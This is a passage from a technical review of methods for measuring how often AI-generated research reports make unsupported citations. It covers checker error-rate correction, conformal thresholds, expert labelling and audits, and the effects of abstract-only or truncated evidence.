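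Lee and colleagues state that the correction requires the checker to have the same error rates on the labelled claims and the scored claims, although the two sets may contain different shares of unsupported claims. That assumption fails here. Researchers sometimes have to rely on it without testing it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of review comments, using error rates from a labelled set that contained no pairs of two human-written comments. The paper calls the assumption that the rates transfer "plausible but untested".

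A checker's error rates can change even within one subject. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a language model grade two other models' answers to the same biology exam questions. For this grader, *r* + *s* − 1, the denominator of the correction, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in the estimate. Since error rates can differ between models, the safest source of labels is a sample of the reports being scored.

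In the extreme case, a checker accepts everything and the denominator is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes something close to this in a test of AI agents that handle transactions, where the judge flagged no defects. A reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless someone labels a sample by hand.

### How many labels does the correction need?

The corrected rate inherits uncertainty from the labels as well as from the reports. Lee and colleagues give a formula for it. In the notation used above, if the checker scores *n* claims, and people label *m*₁ supported and *m*₀ unsupported claims to estimate *r* and *s*, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

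[ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − π)² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁ + π² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀ ] / (*r* + *s* − 1)²

Checking more reports shrinks only the first term. For the checker with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, suppose the true rate is 5% and so many claims are scored that the first term is negligible. With 100 labelled claims of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, too wide to be useful for a rate of 5%. Nearly all of it comes from uncertainty about recall. Raising the number of supported claims to 1,000 cuts the margin to about 3 points.

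Labelling 200 randomly chosen claims from the reports without using the checker would also give a margin of about 3 points. When unsupported claims are rare, direct labelling can be the better use of an expert's time. The correction helps most when the true rate is near one half and the checker is accurate. Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and the correction did not beat using the human labels directly for any of them. A checker can still be useful for choosing which claims to look at first.

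### A threshold with a guarantee

Goo and colleagues also tried to limit how many unsupported citations the checker misses. They used a statistical method called conformal prediction to set a cutoff from labelled examples. The method guarantees that, on new examples, the cutoff will catch at least a chosen share of the unsupported citations, such as 90%.

The method uses only the checker's scores for citations that people have labelled unsupported. Low scores mean that the checker sees little support. Let α be the share that may escape, and sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Then

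- *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number;
- the threshold is τ = *x*ₖ;
- the system flags any new citation that scores τ or less.

With 99 labelled examples and α = 10%, *k* is 90, so the threshold τ is the 90th-lowest score. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the 99 scores. In at least 90 of those positions, its score is no higher than τ, so the chance of catching it is at least 90%. This holds however the scores are distributed and however good the checker is, but a poor checker needs a higher threshold, which flags more good citations.

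The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the new unsupported citation could just as well have been one of the labelled ones. If new unsupported citations are harder to spot than the labelled ones, they are no longer equally likely to fall at each position among them, and the guarantee fails.

Goo and colleagues built their labelled examples from 1,375 questions about research papers in the QASA dataset, pairing each answer with a passage from the same paper that did not support it. These mismatches are easy to detect, and AttrScore gave them an average score of 0.20. On held-out examples of the same kind, a threshold of 0.42 detected 90% of the mismatches, matching the target rate.

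The researchers then applied the same threshold to SciFact's 71 contradicted claims, whose passages are on the right topic. These claims scored 0.50 on average, and the threshold caught 37% of them (confidence interval 26% to 48%). A threshold set to catch 98% of the easy examples still caught only 61% of the hard ones.

Recalibrating on the hard examples restored the 90% catch rate but raised the threshold to 0.83. At that threshold, the system would flag about 46% of the citations in the scientific answers, which is more than most people would review. At the original threshold, it flagged 3% for OpenScholar and 6% for PaperQA2. Goo and colleagues consider contradicted claims close to the hardest case, so the catch rate for ordinary bad citations is probably between 37% and 90%.

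They advise users to label at least 200 flagged citations from their own system and recalibrate. But a sample of flagged citations leaves out unsupported ones with high scores, which are the most likely to go undetected. A random sample would include them but require much more labelling. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 unsupported ones means labelling about 4,000.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* found the same weakness in a related method, which deletes low-scoring claims so that the rest meets an accuracy target. When the labelled claims came from GPT-4 and the test claims from another model, accuracy could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled set raised accuracy again, but the method then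 deleted every claim in many more answers.

### The cardiology-guideline audit

Another way to judge a checker is to review its flags by hand. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, did this for every claim flagged on a checker's first pass. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and compared each with five passages from European Society of Cardiology guidelines. The researchers repeated this three times with each of four retrieval methods and collected 606 flags, each for a claim the checker labelled as contradicted.

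| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the guidelines contradict the claim | 284 | 47% |
| Checker error: the claim is consistent with the guidelines | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Correct in a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Taking the flags at face value would give about twice as many hallucinations as the audit confirmed. Whether the 87 flags in the last two rows are mistakes depends partly on how hallucination is defined. Those claims have no support in the guidelines the checker used, so an evaluator who measures support might count them as unsupported. The other 235 flags are mistakes under any definition.

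Many of the flags were repeats, so they covered only 160 distinct claims. Of these, 59 were true hallucinations and 75 were checker errors. Two-thirds of the hallucinations were small departures from the guideline, such as a changed numerical threshold or a recommendation stated too strongly. Errors like these are hard to tell apart from acceptable rewording.

A doctor who did not see the checker's verdicts also reviewed 100 claims it had accepted and found five errors. The sample included every claim that a second model had disputed, and those were wrong far more often than the rest. After adjusting for this oversampling, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. By that estimate, the checker caught 284 errors and missed about 452.

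The checker flagged 4.1% of all claims, close to the estimated 4.9% that are truly wrong, but only because its false alarms and misses roughly cancelled out. The 4.9% estimate is uncertain because it rests on five errors and one doctor's judgement, and the true share could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 8.4%. The answers were also written without retrieval, so the results are better evidence about the checker than about reports written from retrieved sources.

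A checker can have all the evidence it needs and still give the wrong verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) examined 34 general-knowledge and news claims that their system had wrongly labelled "not enough information". The model had all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. It declined to decide on 15, and automatic consistency rules overturned its decision on the other 18. In one of these, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules found no passage to back that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

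### When checkers report similar totals

Some studies use several checkers and take similar totals as a sign that the result is reliable. In *SciRAG*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a system that follows citations between papers and writes literature reviews. They took the sentences without citations from 100 of its outputs and asked three language models whether the retrieved text supported each one. GPT-4o judged 6.0% unsupported, DeepSeek-R1 5.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.6%. The researchers call these results highly consistent and conclude that the vast majority of the system's output is well grounded.

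The checkers could have similar totals and still flag different sentences. Out of 1,000 sentences, the three models would have flagged 60, 53 and 66. The number of sentences with at least one flag would be between 66, if the flags overlapped as much as possible, and 179, if they did not overlap at all. For a reader who wants to examine every doubtful sentence, the unsupported rate could therefore be anywhere between 6.6% and 17.9%. The study does not report the overlap. On the 300 citations, AttrScore and GPT-4o also had fairly similar totals, 13 and 20, but only five flags in common. If GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 agreed at the same rate, they would share about 17 of their 60 and 53 flags.

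The three totals may be close because the checkers are about equally strict, since all three are large general models doing the same task. The wide range that Goo and colleagues found came from comparing different kinds of checker.

Agreement between checkers on individual sentences would be better evidence, but two checkers can make the same mistake. In the cardiology audit, GPT-5.4 rechecked all 606 flags using the same passages and instructions. It confirmed 82% of the true hallucinations but also agreed with 113 of the 235 flags that the audit found wrong. Requiring both models to agree would have removed only about half of the false alarms.

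*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a measure that separates shared mistakes from ordinary agreement. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two checkers' accuracies, and let *c* be the share of claims on which both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, that share would be

*c*₀ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

The error consistency is (*c* − *c*₀) / (1 − *c*₀), which corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's κ. It is 1 when both checkers fail on the same claims. Two checkers that are each right 90% of the time would be right or wrong together on 82% of claims by chance (*c*₀ = 0.82). If they were actually right or wrong together on 91% of claims (*c* = 0.91), their error consistency would be 0.5, and a second verdict would add much less than it appears to. The calculation needs gold labels, because without them nobody can tell a shared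 mistake from a correct verdict.

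## Can human experts supply the right answers?

Researchers measure a checker's errors against gold labels, so a mistake in the labels looks like a mistake by the checker. The labels usually come from a few qualified people. To test DEER's checker, for example, Han and colleagues had two people with a master's degree or similar experience in the field independently judge 100 claims. The two then discussed the claims they disagreed on, and the verdict they agreed on became the gold label.

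The formula for how often two checkers with independent errors agree also applies to a checker and the labels used to score it. If the labels are 90% accurate, a checker that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right only 86% of the time, and a perfect checker only 90%.

### How often do experts agree?

Experts agree most when they have a clear claim and the paper to check it against. In *SciVer* (2025), a benchmark of claims about scientific papers, a second expert's verdict matched the original label 94.0% of the time. It is harder to sort faulty citations into types, such as numerical errors and over-generalisations. Two annotators in *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) reached a Cohen's κ of 0.76 on 15 citations and 0.63 on another 49.

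Experts can disagree about which evidence is relevant to a claim. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts judged the same five claims with the same evidence, after several rounds of improvements to the task. All five experts found no relevant abstracts for three of the claims. For the other two claims, half of the verdicts were "no relevant abstracts".

A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial product, asked experts and models whether answers stated particular claims. The average κ was 0.59 between an expert and Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, but 0.48 between two experts. This does not prove that the model is better than the experts, though a more accurate judge could produce the same pattern. If two experts are each right 80%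 of the time and all errors are independent, the experts agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of yes-or-no questions. A judge that is always right agrees with each expert on 80% of them, and a judge that is right 90% of the time agrees on 74%.

High agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two people can miss the same error. In a pilot for DeepFact, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators often deferred to the first when the report was even slightly outside their speciality.

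### DeepFact's hidden claims

Huang and colleagues measured the experts' accuracy directly by mixing claims with known answers into the claims they checked. The experts were doctoral students who had published in fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each expert wrote six research questions in their own speciality, and deep research systems wrote a report on each question. The expert then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers sampled about 40 claims per report, favouring those that were central to its argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

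A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. About one in five of these were supported claims, narrow statements that their citations clearly confirmed. The researchers created the unsupported ones by altering sentences from the reports. For example, they changed the share of bacterial cells that carry an antibiotic resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. In another case, they swapped the citations to two papers. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

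Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), although they reported high confidence. Answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims were altered sentences. The experts caught between 64 and 87 of these, depending on how many of the 23 supported claims they judged correctly, so they missed at least a quarter. A perfect checker scored against the experts' verdicts would have scored only 60.8%.

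The figure may not apply to ordinary claims. The researchers altered sentences to introduce realistic errors that are easy to overlook, and only 27% of the unaltered test claims were unsupported. The experts also had to search the literature to judge whether claims were true. Comparing a claim with a passage already found is easier, so labels of whether the passage supports the claim are probably more accurate.

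### The audit-then-score procedure

Huang and colleagues conclude that gold labels should be open to revision. Their procedure, audit-then-score, works as follows:

1. Experts check the claims alone, which gives each claim a first label and a written reason.
2. A checker, called the challenger, judges every claim and gives its own reasons.
3. Where its verdict differs from the current label, the challenger submits its evidence.
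4. An auditor compares the two sets of reasons and changes the label only if the challenger's evidence or reasoning is stronger.
5. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark.
6. The researchers score the challenger against the new version.

The experts served as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger challenger each round. They did not know how good the challengers were, and the instructions warned them that both the challengers and their own earlier verdicts could be wrong.

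| Round | Challenger | Hidden claims judged correctly | Claims needing expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents, a general research agent, with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact's checker with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 |
| 3 | DeepFact's checker with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

The three audits together took about a third of the experts' total time. An audit cannot correct an error that the expert and the challenger share, because nothing prompts the expert to look again. In round 1, both were wrong about 16 hidden claims, and all 16 labels stayed wrong, though a later challenger could still catch these errors.

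### Does the model's argument sway the experts?

Experts might accept a challenger's argument because it is fluent and confident. The labels would then drift towards the model's opinions, and the model would score well against them.

People also lean towards a model's answers in other settings. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled texts, and those who saw a model's suggestions chose labels closer to the model's. Scoring models against the resulting labels raised F1 by as much as 0.56 for some categories. The tasks were subjective, however, so the workers often had no fact to look up. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people checking facts also relied too much on a model when its explanation was wrong but convincing.

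Giving people the evidence may help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 non-experts decide whether to accept a model's verdicts on claims. Participants found the underlying documents more useful than anything else they were shown. They consulted the documents less when the model also explained its verdict, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak.

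DeepFact's hidden claims allow a more direct test. In round 1, the experts and the challenger disagreed on 63 of them. The experts changed their verdict on 32 of the 40 claims the challenger was right about (80%), and on four of the 23 it was wrong about (17%). If fluency alone had persuaded them, the two percentages would have been similar.

This is good evidence that the experts could tell strong arguments from weak ones, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the arguments. No group of experts checked the claims a second time without a model, so part of the improvement could have come from the second look. Because most of the hidden claims were altered, anything that made the experts more suspicious would also have raised their score. Suspicion can't explain the whole rise, since the experts finished with 130 correct answers and rejecting every claim would have given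 120.

The hidden claims also have clear answers, but an argument may be more persuasive when the evidence is ambiguous. One report called reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty. The expert labelled this claim "inconclusive" because reviews of the field do not establish that reinforcement learning is better than the alternatives. A hidden claim about a number cannot show whether a model's argument could change an expert's mind about a judgement like that.

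DeepFact's results are also partly circular. Its own checker was the challenger in two of the three audits, and the checker's reported accuracy of 83.4% is measured against the labels the audits produced. Part of its lead over other checkers may therefore come from having helped to shape those labels. But no other checker beat it on the hidden claims, whose answers the researchers had fixed beforehand, so the lead is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Huang and colleagues recognise the risk of drift and plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

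People who change their verdict after seeing a model's may be correcting a mistake. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors at judging whether web passages supported the sentences that cited them. The assessors chose the same label as GPT-4o (full, partial or no support) 56% of the time when working from scratch and 72% when they could see its label. The two conditions covered different questions, which may account for some of the increase. Another person then judged a sample of the disagreements from scratch. Where the assessors had not seen GPT-4o's label, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Some assessors had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others seem to have relied on what they already knew.

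### The ScholarQA-CS2 study

Hwang and colleagues, at Ai2, tested the checker behind ScholarQA-CS2 against human judgements. At first they let experts choose which claims to assess, but the experts often chose different claims from the checker. So in a follow-up, 15 researchers in AI and language processing used excerpts from the cited sources to assess 80 claims that the checker had also judged. They were told to mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources supported every aspect of it.

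The researchers and the checker agreed on whether a claim was fully supported for 69% of the 80 claims, and on whether an individual citation backed its claim in 75% of cases. When they disagreed about full support, the checker accepted about 21 claims that the researchers did not (85% of the disagreements) and was stricter on about four. Its unsupported rate on these claims would therefore be about 22 percentage points lower than the researchers'.

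Some of this gap comes from unclear writing. Claims from Elicit, a commercial research assistant, often confused the researchers, and excluding those claims raised agreement to 75% on full support and 81% on individual citations. The researchers may also have made mistakes like those of the assessors in Thakur and colleagues' study, and the follow-up had no third person to settle disagreements.

Greater expertise did not always bring experts' ratings closer to the checker's. Hwang and colleagues had one group of experts judge reports on existing questions in or near their field. A second group judged reports on questions they had written themselves, about topics they knew intimately. Both groups rated the reports' citations, and the researchers compared how often the ratings and the checker favoured the same report in each pair. For citation recall, they agreed 63.3% of the time in the first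 group and 53.3% in the second. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature well expect more support for a claim. However, with only 60 and 75 comparisons, the gap could easily be chance. The second group also saw different questions, and reports from another system in place of Elicit's.

The more specialised experts agreed with the model more often than the less specialised ones about which paragraphs were relevant to the question (54.7% against 43.3%). The researchers later showed experts 151 of their disagreements with the model about relevance, along with its reasoning where available. Both groups kept their own answer in 15–17% of cases. The less specialised experts adopted the model's answer more often, while the others more often called the difference subjective. Without known answers, nobody can tell whether the less specialised experts learned from the model's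 reasoning or merely deferred to it.

### Why preferences are a poor test of support

Many benchmarks skip such detailed checks. Their developers ask people which of two reports they prefer and count how often the automatic score picks the same one. Hwang and colleagues also did this with 600 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs, counting a tie as a possible answer. The benchmark's overall score matched the experts' preferences 51.6% of the time, and citation recall alone matched them 41.9% of the time.

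The low figure for citation recall is weak evidence about whether it measures support. Even a perfect measure of support would rank reports differently from a reader who preferred one for its coverage or organisation despite its weaker citations. Asking experts about the citations directly is a fairer test. Among the less specialised experts, agreement on citation recall was 63.3% when they rated the citations and 43.3% when they gave an overall preference. The direct question did not raise agreement on citation precision, which was 50.0%, against 53.3% for overall preference.

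Citations also affect which answers people prefer, in ways that have little to do with whether they support the claims. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' choices between answers from models with web search. Irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as citations that supported their claims (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), while citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that people judging scientific answers preferred fewer but more varied citations.

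How often a metric agrees with experts' preferences depends heavily on which systems are compared. When Hwang and colleagues compared only a strong system with a weak one, the benchmark's score matched the experts' preferences 83.7% of the time, but with two similar systems the figure was 43.4%. A developer could therefore make a metric look well validated by testing it on systems that are easy to tell apart.

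Preferences and direct judgements of support are both more useful for ranking whole systems, because individual differences partly average out. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), a model and human assessors ranked systems similarly on support, though their scores varied more on individual topics. A checker that is too lenient with every system can still rank them much as humans do while giving very different rates of support.

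### Can checkers be both too lenient and too strict?

ScholarQA-CS2's checker accepted many claims that researchers rejected. Yet when Goo and colleagues tested five checkers on SciFact, four rejected at least half of the supported claims. These findings are compatible because they involve different checkers, prompts, evidence and claims.

A checker's design can matter more than the model it uses. Huang and colleagues ran several checkers, all using GPT-4.1, on the same DeepFact claims. The specificities below are approximate and calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

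| Checker | Recall on supported claims | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.8 |
| DeepFact's checker | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| GPT-Researcher | 0.99 | 0.25 |

VeriScore and SAFE often label a claim "unsupported" when their searches find no match. GPT-Researcher uses a wider range of sources but tends to count a source as support just for being on the right topic, so it marked about three-quarters of the unsupported claims as supported.

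How strictly a model judges support can depend on the claims and evidence. GPT-4o rejected more than half of the supported SciFact claims in Goo and colleagues' test, but it was more lenient than the human assessors in Thakur and colleagues' study, where it labeled 18% of the sentences "no support" and the assessors labeled 35% that way. SciFact's claims are worded differently from their evidence, which makes support easy to miss, whereas a small exaggeration can go unnoticed in a sentence that closely follows its passage. The prompts also differed, and Thakur and colleagues' included a "partial support" option.

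How lenient a checker looks also depends on how strict the human annotators were. The researchers in Hwang and colleagues' study had to reject a claim if any part of it lacked support, while SciFact's annotators accepted some claims that go beyond the abstract. Huang and colleagues' checker disagreed with the label on 29 of 188 SciFact claims. When they examined those 29, they found 12 cases in which the abstract did not justify the label. Correcting for mistakes like these raised the checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. The corrected estimate is probably somewhat too high, because they re-examined only the disagreements and would have missed any errors that the checker and the labels shared.

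## How does the evidence shown to the checker change the score?

Even a perfect checker will reject a sound claim if the text it receives leaves out the supporting evidence. The claim then counts as unsupported in the final rate, just as a fabricated one would.

Suppose a report makes five correct claims about trial A, and the evidence for each is in a different part of the trial's paper. The table shows the unsupported rate a perfect checker would report as it reads more of the paper.

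| What the checker reads | Claim that it can now confirm | Unsupported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Trial A tested Q in adults with migraine." | 80% |
| Title and abstract | "Headache days fell from eight to six a month." | 60% |
| All of the running text | "They fell by 40% in patients who took Q daily." | 40% |
| Text and tables | "One patient in ten had nausea." | 20% |
| Text, tables and figures | "Most of the fall came in the first month." | 0% |

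An excerpt or a cut-off text could confirm any number of these claims, depending on which lines it contains.

When evidence is missing, the checker's verdict is usually "not enough information", so a study that counts only contradicted claims as errors mostly avoids penalizing correct claims for missing evidence. But it can miss real errors. Suppose a paper's abstract reports that treatment Q helped adults, and its results section shows no benefit in men. The claim "Q helps men and women alike" contradicts the paper, but a checker shown only the abstract has no grounds to mark it as contradicted.

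### What abstracts leave out

Many evaluations use abstracts because they are short and nearly always free. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often an abstract is enough. The statements it tests come from dictyBase, a database whose curators write short notes on the genes of the amoeba *Dictyostelium* and cite at least one paper for each statement. A language model, Llama-3.3, compared 1,656 of these statements with the abstracts of the cited papers. Because some statements cite several papers, there were 1,857 pairs to compare.

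| What the abstract supports | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The detailed claim | 816 | 44% |
| Only the core of the claim | 654 | 35% |
| Too little to judge | 387 | 21% |

A checker that read only abstracts and required full support would reject 56% of these citations, even though specialists chose them. For example, one curator noted that the activity of the gene *pkaC* starts low and peaks 20 hours into development, but the abstract of the cited paper describes the study in general terms and does not mention this pattern.

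A language model rather than biologists assigned the labels, but a search experiment suggests that they are meaningful. Wang and colleagues tested whether a retrieval system could find the cited paper from the curator's statement, first using abstracts alone and then adding the full text of papers with an accessible PDF. For claims with an insufficient abstract, adding full text raised the share of searches that found the cited paper among the top 1,000 candidates from 78% to 97%. For claims that the abstract supported in detail, the share was already 99% with abstracts alone. We would expect this pattern if the missing evidence was in the body of the paper. But some curators' citations may be wrong, and reports that make less specific claims would lose less when checked against abstracts alone.

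In some fields, abstracts routinely omit a particular detail. In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) had a model report the magnetic order (how the atoms' magnetic moments line up) of 18 materials. A full description includes a propagation vector, which describes how the pattern repeats through the crystal. When the model worked from abstracts, it left out the vector for 85% of the orders it reported. The MagTrace system, which reads full papers as well as abstracts, left it out for 50%, though it also searches more widely.

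Sun and Peng still check every citation against the abstract, which makes the check equally strict for free and paywalled papers, but perhaps not for different systems. A check against abstracts could well favour a system that wrote from the same abstracts. Abstracts contradicted 5% of the citations from the model that had written from abstracts and 7% of those from MagTrace, though this gap is small enough to be chance.

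A checker also sometimes accepts a claim when the evidence lacks a detail. Sun and Peng labelled 31 difficult citations by hand, and their checker was wrong on eight. Its most common error was to accept a claim about a specific magnetic pattern when the abstract described the pattern only in general terms.

### How models respond to incomplete evidence

*DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) found that models differ greatly in how they treat an incomplete abstract. The study used SCitance, a set of 656 claims taken from sentences with citations in scientific papers. Each claim comes with an abstract and is labelled "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough information". GPT-3.5, an older model, created the contradicted claims by negating real sentences.

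Four models labelled 565 of the claims using the abstracts alone. GPT-5.4 labelled 33% of the supported claims "not enough information", and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same for 29%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, accepting 34% of the claims for which the abstract lacked the information. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the most balanced. It correctly labelled 81% of supported claims, 86% of contradicted claims and 74% of those without enough information.

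These tendencies affect the unsupported rate differently. Suppose a report has 100 claims, of which the abstracts support 80 and do not settle 20. At the error rates on SCitance, GPT-5.4 would report an unsupported rate of 47–50% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 28%. The true rate is 20% when the claims are checked against abstracts, and it might be lower when they are checked against full papers.

### DeepSciVerify's two stages

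Sadeghi and colleagues built a checker, DeepSciVerify, that reads the full paper only when the abstract does not settle the claim:

1. GPT-5.4 compares the claim with the abstract. If it answers "supported" or "contradicted", that is the final verdict.
2. If it answers "not enough information", the system looks for a free copy of the full paper and cuts it into chunks. A vector search then selects up to two chunks that are closest to the claim, ignoring any with a cosine similarity below 0.5.
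3. GPT-4 reads the selected chunks together with the abstract and gives the final verdict.

GPT-5.4's caution is useful in the first stage because doubtful claims get a second check instead of being rejected immediately. A less cautious model would decide more claims from the abstract, including some for which the abstract has too little evidence. Checking abstracts first also saves time. Finding a full paper usually took about two seconds, but the slowest 5% of searches took nearly a minute or more.

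The researchers tested the system on the remaining 91 claims. They also ran each model alone, with and without access to the full paper when the abstract did not settle the claim. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Checker | Abstract only | With full text when needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.4 | 75.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
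| DeepSciVerify (GPT-5.4, then GPT-4) | – | 86.7 |

DeepSciVerify scored 4.5 points higher than the best abstract-only result, a difference of about four claims. Among the single models, GPT-5.4 gained most from the full text, probably because it requested the full text most often. GPT-4's score fell slightly, by the equivalent of less than one claim.

The first stage settled 61 of the 91 claims, 57 of them correctly. The other 30 went to the second stage, where GPT-4 correctly labelled 13 as supported or contradicted and nine as "not enough information", and mislabelled eight.

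The test cannot measure how much the full text contributed, because SCitance's labels are based on the abstracts. If a paper supports a claim that its abstract does not mention, SCitance still labels the claim "not enough information". A checker that correctly finds the evidence in the full paper is then marked wrong. Some of GPT-4's eight errors may be of this kind.

The labels also make the 13 successes harder to interpret. According to SCitance, the abstracts of those papers already supported or contradicted the claims, so GPT-5.4 had missed evidence it was given. GPT-4 read the abstract along with the chunks and might have corrected some of these verdicts from the abstract alone. The comparison has no run in which GPT-4 rechecked the same claims using only the abstract, so some of the gain could come from having a second model check them. A better test would use labels from experts who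 had read the whole paper.

### Cut-off text and selected passages

Checkers often read only part of a document because the model has a length limit or long inputs cost more. The simplest method is to keep the beginning and discard the rest. Goo and colleagues, who compared five checkers on scientific answers, warn that cutting a passage to a fixed length this way inflates the unsupported rate severalfold. Their own checker reads the whole passage in overlapping pieces, so support anywhere in it counts.

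Even a modest cut can have this effect when the true rate is low. Let π be the true unsupported rate and *f* the share of the passage that the checker reads. If the evidence for each supported claim is in one place, and is equally likely to be anywhere in the passage, a perfect checker would report

π + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)

If the true hallucination rate is 5%, cutting off the last fifth of each passage raises the reported rate to 24%. The effect is smaller if the evidence tends to come early in the passage.

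Selecting relevant passages is better than keeping only the beginning of a source, but the selection can miss the evidence. *RefVerifier* tested this directly on 100 claims from biomedical papers. The models judged each claim twice, once with the passages people had marked as evidence and once with the three passages the tool had selected. Accuracy was 5 to 17 percentage points lower with the tool's passages for all seven combinations of model and setting. For the most accurate combination, it fell from 73% to 64%.

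DeepSciVerify's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 83.3% when Sadeghi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 choose the passages instead of vector search. They suggest that GPT-5.4 picked passages that were on topic but did not establish the claim, and that GPT-4 then accepted them as support. The test set was small, so the drop amounts to about three verdicts.

Summaries pose a similar problem because they omit details that a claim may depend on. Huang and colleagues built a checker that uses follow-up questions to try to recover such details.

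Tables and figures can disappear even when the checker receives the "full text". A program that extracts text from a PDF may scramble the columns of a table, and a text-only checker cannot read a graph. *VERIRAG* (Mohole, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking healthcare claims, uses software that recognises tables and lists and preserves their structure. Missing tables and figures probably affect the unsupported rate most in fields where papers report their main results in them.

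### Sources that the checker cannot open

Sadeghi and colleagues searched for all 412 papers that SCitance cites. They found the full text for 80.8%, only the abstract for 18.0%, and neither for 1.2%. In total, they found an abstract for 94.9%. The full-text figure may be slightly too high because part of a paper could be counted as full text. The system accepts any document with at least 1,500 characters of text that does not look like a correction notice.

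The full text of a cited paper is often unavailable to the checker, and access varies by field. RefVerifier tried to retrieve 992 references from 23 randomly selected papers. It obtained the full text of 86% of those in computer science and physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. Suppose that 10% of claims in every field are truly unsupported, that each claim cites one paper, and that the evaluator counts a claim as unsupported whenever the paper is unavailable. The measured unsupported rate would be about 23% in computer science and 69% in biomedicine, even though the true rate is the same in both.

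During RefVerifier's trial with reviewers, the tool downloaded only the free first pages of some paywalled papers. It then labelled the claims "Not Supported" instead of warning that it could not read the source.

Leaving out claims whose sources are missing prevents those gaps from lowering the score. In *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), which evaluates machine-written literature surveys, a missing abstract can prevent the judge from assessing a citation but by default does not lower the citation score. However, the remaining claims may not be typical. RefVerifier obtained 90% of references from 2020–2022 and 45% of those from before 2015, so excluding missing papers shifts the sample towards recent work.

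The problem is greater for reports on older research. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven deep research agents looked for papers published before 2005 on how a heart protein binds calcium. Of the real papers they cited, 37% were closed or paywalled.

### Half credit for titles

ScholarQA-CS2 takes a middle course. *AstaBench* (2025), which introduced this set of questions, gives the rule for citation recall:

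- A claim scores 1 if its citations fully support it and include at least one supporting quotation.
- It scores 0.5 if there is no supporting quotation but the judge considers the claim supported on the basis of the paper's title.
- Otherwise it scores 0.

Citation precision works similarly, and a citation that appears to support its claim but has no quotation gets half credit. Hwang and colleagues explain that a system may have only a paper's title because copyright prevents it from using the text. Language models without retrieval also often return only titles.

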